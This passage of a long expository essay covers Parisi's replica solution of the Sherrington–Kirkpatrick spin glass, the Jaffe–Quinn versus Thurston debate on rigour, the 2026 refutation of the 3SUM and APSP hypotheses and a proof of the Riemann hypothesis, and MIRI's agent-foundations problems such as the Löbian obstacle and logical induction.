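exp( (β²N/4) Σ Qₐᵦ² ),

where the sum runs over all a and b from 1 to n. Here Qₐᵦ is the overlap of replicas a and b, the average of σᵢᵃσᵢᵇ over all the spins. It is 1 if the two replicas are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated. The random couplings have disappeared, but the replicas now affect one another through their overlaps.

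For large N, one set of overlaps dominates the average, and the problem is to find it. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick assumed that every pair of different replicas has the same overlap q, a natural assumption because nothing distinguishes one replica from another. This assumption gave them a formula in n, and they let n go to zero, although the derivation makes sense only when n is a whole number.

### The negative entropy

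At zero temperature, the formula gave an entropy per spin of about −0.16, which is impossible. The entropy per spin is the logarithm of the number of lowest-energy arrangements, divided by N, and it cannot be negative because there is always at least one such arrangement. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick reported the problem in their paper. In Charbonneau's *From the replica trick to the replica symmetry breaking technique* (2022), a history based partly on interviews, Sherrington recalls that the referee, David Thouless, would let them call the model "solvable" but not "exactly solvable". Thouless had the algebra checked, and it was right. Kirkpatrick later used simulations to estimate the lowest energy per spin at about −0.76, while the formula gave −0.798.

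Physicists blamed the equal overlaps rather than the replica trick. *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists* (2022) describes this choice as somewhat surprising. Thouless already suspected the equal overlaps in November 1975, and added in a letter that it was hard to argue about such things "when n is zero". In 1978 Jairo de Almeida and Thouless showed that at low temperatures the symmetric solution stops being a minimum once n falls below a critical value between 0 and 1. Others checked the order of the limits in n and N and found no problem with it.

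The calculation showed that the replicas must fall into unequal relationships, but not which ones. Alan Bray and Michael Moore divided the replicas into two groups, but their scheme violated the basic requirement that the average of Zⁿ approaches 1 as n approaches 0. André Blandin grouped them in pairs. Giorgio Parisi, then working mainly on particle physics, took up the problem around Christmas 1978 because he disliked leaving an unexplained wrong answer in the literature. He tried groups of any whole-number size m. Larger groups brought the entropy closer to zero but did not improve the energy.

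In 1979 Parisi let m be a fraction between 0 and 1, which meant, for example, dividing the replicas into groups of half a replica each. He calls the idea crazy in his lecture, but he wanted to see whether the numbers were right before worrying about the rest. The entropy rose to −0.01, and the energy came close to the simulated value. As he tells it, a referee found the approach senseless but the numbers reasonable, and recommended publication. The referee also wanted him to delete a remark that one could keep subdividing the groups forever.

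By then Parisi had carried out the endless subdivision. The single overlap q became a whole function, the zero-temperature entropy came out as zero, and the lowest energy per spin as −0.7633. In modern notation, his formula for the large-N limit of the average of (log Z)/N is the minimum, over all probability distributions μ on the interval from 0 to 1, of

log 2 + Φ(0,0) − (β²/2) ∫₀¹ t·μ([0,t]) dt.

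The function Φ(t,x) starts from Φ(1,x) = log cosh x and solves, backwards in t,

∂Φ/∂t = −(β²/2) [ ∂²Φ/∂x² + μ([0,t])·(∂Φ/∂x)² ].

If μ puts all its weight on one value q, this reduces to Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's formula. Parisi did not work out what the function meant until 1982. It describes how likely two arrangements, drawn independently from the same system, are to have a given overlap. The system has many competing states, whose overlaps are structured like a family tree.

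Moore remembers that physicists accepted the scheme quickly, but Mourrat (2024), in *An informal introduction to the Parisi formula*, writes that opinions varied at first. The derivation is strange, and the formula takes a minimum where a more natural argument would suggest a maximum.

### The proof by Guerra and Talagrand

By the early 1990s, simulations agreed with Parisi's formula, but Parisi worried that the symmetry might actually break in a more complicated way. Nobody had even proved that the average of (log Z)/N approaches a limit. Francesco Guerra and Fabio Toninelli proved this in 2002 by comparing systems of different sizes.

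Guerra then compared the model with a simpler one. The easiest version of the argument starts with spins that ignore one another, each in its own random magnetic field of strength √q. As t runs from 0 to 1, the fields fade out and the interactions fade in. Since the starting system is easy to solve, one only has to add up the changes along the way. For large N, the average of (log Z)/N in the full model is

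log 2 + E[log cosh(β√q·z)] + (β²/4)(1 − q)² − (β²/4) ∫₀¹ E⟨(R − q)²⟩ₜ dt,

where z is a standard normal random number, E averages over the randomness, and R is the overlap of two arrangements drawn independently from the system at stage t. Everything before the last term is the 1975 formula. The last term subtracts an average of squares, so the 1975 formula can only be too high, and it is exact only if the overlaps concentrate at q. Overestimating log Z means underestimating the lowest energy, which is why −0.798 lay below the simulated value.

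Guerra's full argument uses a hierarchy of random fields, with one level for each of Parisi's subdivisions. Again the true value equals Parisi's expression minus a nonnegative remainder. This holds for every choice of parameters, so the true value is at most the minimum of Parisi's expression. This bound explained why Parisi's formula takes a minimum, which had been a mystery.

Michel Talagrand proved the other half, that the true value is no smaller. According to Parisi, this took only a few months. Talagrand published the proof in 2006. *A note on the Guerra and Talagrand theorems* describes the step as showing that Guerra's remainder vanishes. Talagrand applied the interpolation to coupled replicas with prescribed overlaps to bound how much the wrong overlaps could contribute. Dmitry Panchenko later extended the theorem to related models and proved that the overlaps have the tree structure,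 which led to a second proof closer to the physicists' picture. Parisi shared the Nobel Prize in 2021, and Talagrand received the Abel Prize in 2024. But Parisi said in his lecture that nobody could yet turn the original replica calculation into a proof.

### From an exact number to a proof

For the spin glass, a heuristic argument gave an exact number that failed a test. People traced the failure to a faulty assumption, and a proof of the repaired formula came more than two decades later by other methods. Work on twin primes has gone through the same steps, except that the proof is still missing.

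It helped that researchers could test the predictions without relying on the heuristic. They could count primes, and they knew that entropy cannot be negative, whether or not the replica method was valid. Charbonneau argues that Parisi needed both a physicist's casual attitude to rigour and close attention to such constraints, and that a purely formal approach would not have found the answer. But tests can mislead when a correction becomes visible only at sizes nobody can reach, as with prime gaps.

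Mathematicians also had to turn the physics into mathematics. Chatterjee (2026), in *Michel Talagrand and the Rigorous Theory of Mean Field Spin Glasses*, credits much of this to a 1998 paper in which Talagrand broke the subject into concrete mathematical tasks, and to a 2003 book that included open problems of varying difficulty. Earlier conditional results also helped. In the early 1990s, Leonid Pastur and Mariya Shcherbina proved that the 1975 formula is correct if a certain measure of order does not vary between samples of the couplings. That formula fails at low temperatures, so the measure must vary there, which means that no single number can describe the system at those temperatures.

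Within a few years, physicists were applying the replica trick to neural networks and optimisation problems without waiting for the proof, and many of these applications are still unproved. The famous successes don't show how often such unproved answers are wrong, because people remember the heuristics that worked. The estimate by Christiano and colleagues doesn't show this either, since it counts the open problems that have a heuristic argument, not the arguments that turned out to be correct.

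### Jaffe and Quinn against Thurston

By the early 1990s, physicists such as Edward Witten were making striking but unproved claims in geometry and topology. In *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), Jaffe and Quinn asked how mathematicians should treat such work. They compared speculation to theoretical physics and proof to experiment, and thought mathematics needed both. The conjectures they admired, such as André Weil's, were openly speculative, and most of the credit went to the people who proved them.

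They worried about speculation presented as established fact. If a famous mathematician announces a theorem with only a sketch of the proof, anyone who supplies the proof is merely "filling in the details", whereas proving a stated conjecture earns real credit. People therefore avoid the work, which leaves what Jaffe and Quinn call a dead area. They blamed this for the slow start of topology after Henri Poincaré's intuitive paper of 1895. In 1973 Roland Dobrushin and Robert Minlos announced a result on phase transitions in quantum field theory that Jaffe and two colleagues had been trying to prove. Two years later no proof had appeared, so the three resumed their work and eventually found two proofs. Dobrushin and Minlos later retracted the announcement.

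Jaffe and Quinn proposed that authors label speculative work as speculative, ideally in the title, and write "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show". They also proposed that a major share of the credit be reserved for whoever supplies the proof, and that journals stop publishing announcements of results whose full proofs they have not yet accepted.

One of their cautionary examples was William Thurston, who had announced a theorem about the geometry of Haken manifolds, a large class of three-dimensional spaces, but never published the whole proof. They wrote that for many researchers the claim had become "a roadblock rather than an inspiration". Thurston replied in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that the aim of mathematics is human understanding, and that proofs are one way of reaching it. He thought people were uneasy about the computer-assisted proof that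 four colours are enough for any map mainly because they wanted to understand why the result is true.

Thurston's best evidence came from his earlier work on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He had quickly proved major theorems and published the most important ones, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Plenty of good questions remained, but his papers were hard to learn from and newcomers saw little credit left to earn. Jaffe and Quinn's remedies would not have prevented this, because the theorems had proofs. When Thurston worked on three-dimensional spaces, he therefore sent informal notes to about 1,200 people, explained his ways of thinking, and held back some theorems he knew how to prove. Others found and published their own proofs, and the field grew.

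Both sides believed that credit shapes what people work on. Jaffe and Quinn wanted to divide credit more carefully between those who speculate and those who prove. Thurston thought this division would reinforce the habit of measuring progress in theorems, and he wanted mathematicians to value explanation and teaching as well.

In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn answered that Thurston could learn informally from other experts, while most mathematicians depend on a reliable literature. Thurston had pointed out how quickly experts came to believe Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn noted in December 1993 that the details were still unsettled. Their caution was justified, because the proof had a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the following year. Thurston had also correctly conjectured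 that his own theorem extended to all three-dimensional spaces, and he expected the proof to need a different method. Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture established the extension by studying how the shape of a space changes as it flows towards a more uniform one.

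## Computer science built on unproven assumptions

A computer scientist can show that a problem has a fast algorithm by finding one. Showing that it has none requires ruling out every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of, and such proofs are rare. Researchers therefore assume that a few problems whose algorithms have resisted improvement for decades are hard, and prove conditional results of the form "if this problem is hard, so is that one". In October 2026, two of the three main assumptions in one such field, fine-grained complexity, turned out to be false. The Riemann hypothesis, a much older assumption, was proved true in November.

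### The 3SUM and APSP hypotheses

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the numbers and then, for each number a, searches for two others that add up to −a. Each search starts with one pointer at the smallest number and one at the largest. If the pair's sum is too small, the lower pointer moves up, and if it is too large, the upper pointer moves down. Each search takes about n steps, so the whole method takes about n² steps.

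The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) asks for the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network of n points. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm takes each point k in turn and checks, for every pair, whether going through k is shorter than the best route found so far. This takes about n³ steps.

For decades, researchers improved on these methods only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*). The 3SUM hypothesis is that no algorithm solves the problem in time proportional to n^(2−ε), for any fixed ε above zero. The APSP hypothesis is the same claim for n^(3−ε). Algorithms that beat these limits are called truly subquadratic and truly subcubic, respectively. Both hypotheses concern whole numbers no larger than a fixed power of n, on a computer that handles about log n bits in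 one step.

### From 3SUM to points on a line

In the 1990s Anka Gajentaan and Mark Overmars showed that many geometric problems are at least as hard as 3SUM, including deciding whether any three of n points in the plane lie on one line. They used reductions, which turn any fast solution of one problem into a fast solution of another.

Here the reduction replaces each number x with the point (x, x³). Take three different numbers a, b and c. The line through the points for a and b has slope

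(b³ − a³)/(b − a) = a² + ab + b²,

and the line through the points for a and c has slope a² + ac + c². The three points lie on one line exactly when these slopes are equal, which means that

ab + b² − ac − c² = (b − c)(a + b + c) = 0.

Since b and c are different, this happens exactly when a + b + c = 0. For example, −5, 2 and 3 add up to zero, and the points (−5, −125), (2, 8) and (3, 27) lie on the line y = 19x − 30. A solution that uses a repeated number, such as 2, 2 and −4, needs a separate check, which takes only about n log n steps once the numbers are sorted.

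Computing the points takes about n steps, so an algorithm that found three points on a line in time n^1.9 would also solve 3SUM in time n^1.9. Therefore, if the 3SUM hypothesis is true, no truly subquadratic algorithm exists for the geometric problem. The reduction works in only one direction, because it gives no way to solve the geometric problem for arbitrary points with a fast 3SUM algorithm.

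### The problems equivalent to APSP

In 2010 Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Ryan Williams found reductions in both directions between APSP and several other problems. The simplest is Negative Triangle, the problem of deciding whether a network whose links have positive or negative weights contains a triangle with a total weight below zero. Its output is a single yes or no, while the output of APSP is about n² distances, but a truly subcubic algorithm for either problem gives one for the other.

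One direction is easy because an APSP algorithm can find the lightest two-link route between every pair of points, and we can then check whether adding the direct link makes the total negative for any pair.

The other direction takes three steps:

1. Shortest paths reduce to finding the best two-link route from each i to each j, which is the minimum over k of A[i,k] + B[k,j]. Repeating this about log n times is enough, because each round doubles the number of links a route can have.
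2. A binary search finds each minimum. For a guess T, it asks whether some k gives a total below T. If the link between i and j has weight −T, this is the same as asking whether that link lies in a negative triangle.
3. A detector that only says whether a network contains a negative triangle can answer this for all n² links. Divide each of the three sets of points (the i's, the j's and the k's) into n^(2/3) groups of n^(1/3) points, and run the detector on every combination of three groups. Whenever it finds a triangle, mark the link between i and j as a yes, delete it, and run the detector again.

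There are n² combinations, and each of the n² links can be deleted only once, so about 2n² runs are enough. If the detector takes N^(3−ε) steps on N points, each run takes n^(1−ε/3) steps, and the total is about 2n^(3−ε/3). The saving in the exponent shrinks from ε to ε/3, but the total is still less than cubic.

Researchers added many problems to this class, including finding the second shortest simple path through a network and finding the block of a matrix with the largest sum. Decades of failure on each problem then seemed to be evidence that all were hard.

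### The refutation

3SUM and APSP both reduce to Exact Triangle, which MIT's lecture notes *All Edge Sparse Triangles, Exact Triangle* (2024) define as finding a triangle whose weights sum to zero. *Exact-Weight Triangle*, an entry in an online list of open problems (checked August 2026), points out that a truly subcubic algorithm for Exact Triangle would refute both the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses.

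Further reductions remove the weights and lead to All-Edges Sparse Triangle, the problem of finding which links in a network with relatively few links lie in a triangle. Many researchers considered this one of the most reliably hard problems in the field. *Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses* (Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu, 2022) gave further evidence that it is hard by starting from versions of 3SUM and APSP with arbitrary real numbers, for which a fast algorithm seemed even less likely.

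In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published algorithms that solve 3SUM in time n^1.9992 and APSP in time n^2.9995. Both algorithms depend on a faster way to solve All-Edges Sparse Triangle when the network has two sets of N points and a much smaller middle set of D points. Let X be the table of links between the first set and the middle set, and Y the table of links between the middle set and the second set, with 1 for a link and 0 for none. Each entry of the matrix product XY counts the middle points linked to both points in a pair of outer points. The algorithm needs only the entries for pairs that are linked to each other, at most N²/√D of them. Computing these one at a time takes N²√D steps, and computing the whole product takes slightly more than N². The new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, which is less than one step per entry of the full product.

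Fast matrix multiplication relies on identities that multiply small matrices with unusually few multiplications of their entries. Volker Strassen's 1969 identity, for example, multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying such an identity repeatedly to blocks of a large matrix creates a tree with the multiplications at the ends of its branches. The new algorithm uses a 1981 identity by Arnold Schönhage and visits only the branches that the wanted entries need. Each entry needs one multiplication that no other entry uses but shares the rest with many others. In the paper's simplest version, computing N²/√D wanted entries takes only about N²/D^(1/18) multiplications.

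Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm that refuted the hypotheses. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified the algorithm, strengthened it, and worked out further consequences. Claude verified the main results in Lean. The two researchers had already tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. The identity that worked was 45 years old, so the long lack of progress was weaker evidence of hardness than it had seemed.

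The new algorithms have no practical use yet. For a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.017, a saving of less than 2%, which their enormous constant factors outweigh.

### What the refutation changed

The reductions are theorems, so they still hold. Because some of them link equivalent problems, the faster algorithm now gives every problem in the APSP class a truly subcubic algorithm. Other reductions lead to faster algorithms for some versions of the knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Chan and colleagues devised their reduction from the real-number problems to argue for hardness, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams used it to solve those problems faster.

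When 3SUM reduces to a problem but the problem doesn't reduce to 3SUM, the faster algorithm for 3SUM removes the argument that the problem is hard without giving a faster way to solve it. For example, there is no longer a good reason to think that finding three points on a line takes n² steps, but no faster method is known. If all the points lie on three given horizontal lines, however, the problem is equivalent to 3SUM, so a faster algorithm exists.

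The same thing happened to many lower bounds for problems whose data keeps changing. For example, researchers had argued that certain algorithms for updating a matrix inverse were optimal when queries must be very fast. That argument no longer holds, but the main lower bounds for this problem rely on a different range of the assumptions and are unaffected.

The third main assumption, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), has not been refuted either. The problem is to decide whether a logical formula, built from "and", "or" and "not" in a standard form, can be made true by some assignment of true and false to its n variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps, and SETH is the conjecture that no algorithm can solve the problem in (2 − ε)^n steps for any constant ε > 0.

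Researchers already had reasons to trust SETH more than the 3SUM conjecture. 3SUM can be solved with about n log² n comparisons between sums of the numbers, not counting the work of choosing which comparisons to make. When no three numbers add up to zero, there is also a proof of this that a computer can check in about n^1.5 steps. Nobody has found anything comparable for SETH's problem. But this evidence is not conclusive, because SETH's problem also has much faster proofs if the checker may use randomness.

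Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention some possible replacements for the refuted hypotheses. One is to restrict them to "combinatorial" algorithms, which avoid the algebra behind fast matrix multiplication. Most existing reductions would carry over, but "combinatorial", like ARC's "mechanistic", has no agreed definition. Another uses a limit of the new method, which needs a middle set of at most about N^0.12 points, while most earlier reductions produce three sets of similar size. One could assume that this balanced case takes about m^(4/3) steps for m links. This assumption is exact and would preserve many lower bounds, but it would have less support than before because the hardness of 3SUM and APSP can no longer count in its favour.

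Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the outcome "a great success for fine-grained complexity". Vassilevska Williams helped build the field, so she is not neutral, but there is a good argument for their view. The reductions had identified a few problems where a breakthrough would affect everything else, and a single algorithm for one of them did.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

Another conjecture shaped the study of approximation, which means getting close to the best answer when finding it exactly would take too long. A unique game consists of variables, each assigned one of k colours, and rules that each connect two variables. For each colour of the first variable, exactly one colour of the second satisfies the rule. If some colouring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find by choosing a colour for one variable, following the rules to the others, and trying another colour if that fails.

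In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that the task becomes very hard if a few rules must be broken. The exact claim is that for every ε and δ above zero, there is a number of colours k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some colouring satisfies at least 1 − ε of the rules from games in which no colouring satisfies more than δ of them. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

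The conjecture would explain why some algorithms had resisted improvement. The Max-Cut problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published an efficient algorithm that always achieves at least 0.878 of the maximum. Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell later showed that if the conjecture is true and P is not equal to NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better ratio. In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra extended this result to every problem where the goal is to satisfy as many local constraints as possible. Under the same assumptions, one standard method, semidefinite programming, gives the best guarantee that any efficient algorithm can achieve for these problems.

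Some of this work would hold even if the Unique Games Conjecture were false, including a theorem about voting that the Max-Cut argument needed. Mossel, O'Donnell and Krzysztof Oleszkiewicz proved that, among rules for a two-way election in which no single voter has much influence, majority vote is the most robust to random errors in recording the votes.

For years, the evidence was mixed. In 2010 Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found an algorithm for unique games that is slow but still much faster than exhaustive search, which made some researchers doubt the conjecture. In 2018 Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed the proof of the 2-to-2 games theorem, which concerns rules that allow two colours instead of one. It implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish unique games in which about half the rules can be satisfied from those in which almost none can. Khot's conjecture is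 the same statement with "nearly all" in place of "about half".

The theorem also proved part of what the conjecture implies about other problems. A vertex cover is a set of points that touches every link in a network. The conjecture implies that approximating the smallest vertex cover within any factor below 2 is NP-hard, and the theorem proves this for factors below √2, or about 1.41. The 3SUM hypothesis never had this kind of support. Its supporters had lower bounds for restricted types of algorithm, and an algorithm of a different type refuted it.

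### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis covers

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s where the sum itself doesn't converge. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. An exact formula for the number of primes up to x contains a wave for each of these zeros, and a zero with real part β produces a wave of size roughly x^β. If every β is 1/2, the errors in the estimated number of primes are about as small as they can be.

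The generalised Riemann hypothesis makes the same claim about Dirichlet L-functions, which multiply each term of the sum by a weight that repeats in a fixed pattern. One such weight is +1 for numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, −1 for those with remainder 3, and 0 for even numbers. These functions describe how the primes are spread among the possible remainders. The extended hypothesis covers the zeta functions of all number fields, which are number systems made by adding roots of polynomials, such as √2, to the fractions.

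Alpöge's proof of 20 November establishes the Riemann hypothesis and the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions in about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was valid and that its conclusion matched the statement already in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. Their certificate doesn't mention the generalised hypothesis, but Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports successful checks of all five theorems in the release, including the generalised hypothesis. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines.

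Understanding has come more slowly. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with AI systems, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but doesn't prove them. By contrast, human experts had already worked through a weaker AI result from October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). That result ruled out zeros with real part above 7/8.

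The extended hypothesis is still open in general. *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 29 November 2026) adapted Alpöge's method to number fields that come from polynomials with only real roots, and to a related family called CM fields. The argument relies on three published theorems, and Lean has checked the steps from those theorems to the conclusion. The results that cover all number fields are weaker. *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (Thorner, 2026) first ruled out zeros with real part above 1 − 1/6000. According to Cook's *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that limit was soon lowered to 31/32.

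| Version | Status on 1 December 2026 | A result that assumed it |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann | Theorem | The best error bound for counting primes |
| Generalised, for Dirichlet L-functions | Theorem | Miller's fast test for primes |
| Extended, for all number fields | Theorem for some families, open in general | Hooley's proof of Artin's conjecture |

### Which conditional theorems no longer need an assumption

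Helge von Koch proved in 1901 that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from the integral of 1/log t by at most a constant times √x·log x. This is now a theorem, so the primes match Cramér's random set in this respect. Cramér's conditional theorem, that the gap after a prime p is at most a constant times √p·log p, also holds without any assumption, but it is far too weak to settle his prediction about the longest gaps. For the prime just before the gap of 1,132, √p·log p is about 1.4 billion.

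Many other conditional theorems need the generalised Riemann hypothesis. In 1976 Gary Miller described a test for whether a number n is prime, which runs a quick check with one base after another. A prime passes for every base, while a composite number fails for most. Proving that n is prime without testing a huge number of bases requires a guarantee that every composite fails for some small base. Eric Bach showed in 1990 that, under the generalised hypothesis, every composite n fails for some base below 2(log n)². For a 300-digit number, that means testing fewer than a million bases. Programmers usually pick bases at random and accept a tiny chance of error, but Miller's version gives a proof if the hypothesis holds. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a test that runs in polynomial time without any assumption, though it is slower.

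Mathematicians had long since removed the assumption from some other results. In 1923, Hardy and Littlewood assumed a weak form of the generalised Riemann hypothesis to prove that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Ivan Vinogradov proved this without the assumption in 1937, so the new proof adds nothing to that theorem.

Christopher Hooley's 1967 theorem still depends on more than Alpöge proved. It concerns a conjecture by Emil Artin, one case of which is about the decimal expansions of 1/p for primes p. The expansion of 1/7, for instance, repeats every six digits, the longest possible period for 7. Treating the conditions for different primes as independent gives a heuristic estimate that about 37.4% of primes have the longest possible period. Hooley proved this estimate correct by assuming the extended hypothesis for the number fields created by adding roots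 of 10 and roots of 1. Most of these fields are outside the families that Axiom's proof covers.

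## The open problems of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published an agenda of open problems about how an AI system smarter than people could reason reliably. It contained questions but no conjectures, so anyone working on one first had to decide what would count as a solution. In the best cases, researchers found a good definition and then proved that something satisfied it. In 2017 the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant posed an exact yes-or-no question.

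### The 2014 agenda

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, pose fourteen technical problems and one philosophical one. They wanted an account of general reasoning similar to the one Claude Shannon gave for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can search that tree, but the description shows what a practical chess program is approximating.

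| Area | One of the questions | What a solution would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| World-models | What does learning mean for an agent that is part of the world it learns about? | A set of possible worlds that contain the agent, a preference for simple ones, and a way to score the agent |
| Decision theory | Which available action is best? | A way to work out what would happen if a fixed program did something it does not do |
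| Logical uncertainty | How likely is an unproved mathematical statement? | Starting probabilities that a limited reasoner can approximate |
| Reasoning about successors | How can an agent trust one that is smarter than itself? | Grounds for trust that do not require predicting every action |
| Tolerance of error | Can people change an agent's goals on demand? | Goals that give the agent no reason to cause or prevent the change |
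| Learning values | What have the training examples left ambiguous? | A method for finding the gaps and asking about them |

The answers to most of these problems would be definitions, and people would have to judge whether those definitions were satisfactory. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems they thought nobody could safely delegate to an AI system, arguing that it is risky to delegate a task before understanding exactly what it is.

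### Löb's theorem

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T such as Peano Arithmetic (PA), that the action achieves its goal. It is considering building a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't work out everything the successor will do, because if it could, the successor would be no smarter than the agent. It would like to reason in general terms: the successor will act only on what T proves, whatever T proves is true, and so its actions will be good.

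The middle step is the problem, because the agent needs T to prove □φ → φ for each relevant statement φ, where □ now refers to proofs in T. By Löb's theorem, which also lets two FairBots cooperate, T can prove this only if it already proves φ. If T proved □φ → φ for every φ, it would also prove that 0 = 1.

Löb's proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ. T proves that ψ is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ", and Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. The proof then assumes that T proves □φ → φ.

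1. By the choice of ψ, T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ).
2. T can also reason about its own proofs, so it proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
3. T can check any proof in T, and it can prove this fact about itself, so it proves □ψ → □□ψ.
4. Steps 2 and 3 give □ψ → □φ. With the assumption, this gives □ψ → φ.
5. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T has proved ψ. It can verify that proof, so it proves □ψ, and therefore φ.

If φ is the statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, is therefore a special case of Löb's theorem.

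### Tiling agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. They said that an agent "tiles" if it can approve successors that reason as it does, those successors can approve their own, and so on.

The simplest way around the obstacle is to build successors that use weaker formal systems. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be PA plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can trust a successor that uses T₄. After five generations, the successor uses plain PA and can't approve another agent like itself.

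Researchers found two ways to avoid running out of systems. One is an infinite descending sequence in which each system assumes that the next is sound, unless the system's own number encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, PA can check that any particular number encodes no such proof, so each system trusts the next and the sequence never ends.

The other method, parametric polymorphism, adds a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. If the successor proves a statement about κ, and κ is above zero, the agent accepts the same statement about κ − 1. Every generation can then use the same system. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* notes that an agent of this kind can always tile, and can prove that it can. But the agent can use this trust only for goals that still make sense when κ shrinks, such as avoiding a disaster for κ steps.

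Both methods are partial. The agents in the original results accept any action they can prove is good enough, rather than looking for the best one. Trusting successors too much also causes problems. If an agent must press a button at some point but has no reason to do it today, it can reason that its successor will leave the button alone only after proving that someone later will press it. It therefore leaves the job to the successor. Every successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox, and Fallenstein found in 2014 that it also arises in an early form of probabilistic logic.

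Real agents would rely on probabilities more than proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoners. But Armstrong did not show that such reasoners would tile. Demski and colleagues sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. These results use several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it observed anything.

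### What a theory of logical uncertainty had to do

Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone might know exactly how the machine works and still be unsure where the ball will land, because working it out would take too long. Similarly, it is reasonable to assign a 10% probability to the claim that a very distant digit of π is a 7, although the claim is already true or false.

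Researchers proposed many requirements for such probabilities, including these:

- A computer can approximate them more and more closely.
- In the limit they are coherent. For example, the probabilities of φ and "not φ" add up to 1, and every theorem has probability 1.
- A statement that the axioms leave undecided never ends up with probability 0 or 1.
- The reasoner notices patterns before it finds proofs, as with the digits of π.
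- If a general claim is true in every case, its probability approaches 1.
- The reasoner has accurate beliefs about its own probabilities and trusts its future ones.

Some of these conflict. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a desirable set of probabilities in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no computer could approximate it. Their result applies to any computable process that becomes certain of every true statement of the form "every number passes this test", where a computer can run the test on any one number. Such a process must reject some true statements of the more complex form "for every number there is another that passes this test with it".

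Other proposals were computable. In 2012 Demski proposed drawing sentences at random, with short ones more likely, and adding each to a growing theory unless it contradicted it. The probability of a statement is the chance that it ends up in the theory. Paul Christiano proposed another method in 2014. Soares and Fallenstein found neither fully satisfactory and said it was not yet clear which properties of such a method were desirable, or even possible.

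### The logical induction criterion

In September 2016 Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor replaced most of the list with one condition. They treated probabilities as prices in a market. Each day the market sets the price of a share in each mathematical statement between $0 and $1. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a separate process gradually lists the theorems of a system such as PA.

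A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell. It must run in polynomial time, so its running time on day n is at most some fixed power of n, and its trades must change continuously with the prices. Its holdings have a possible value for each assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent with the theorems listed so far. The trader exploits the market if these possible values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit.

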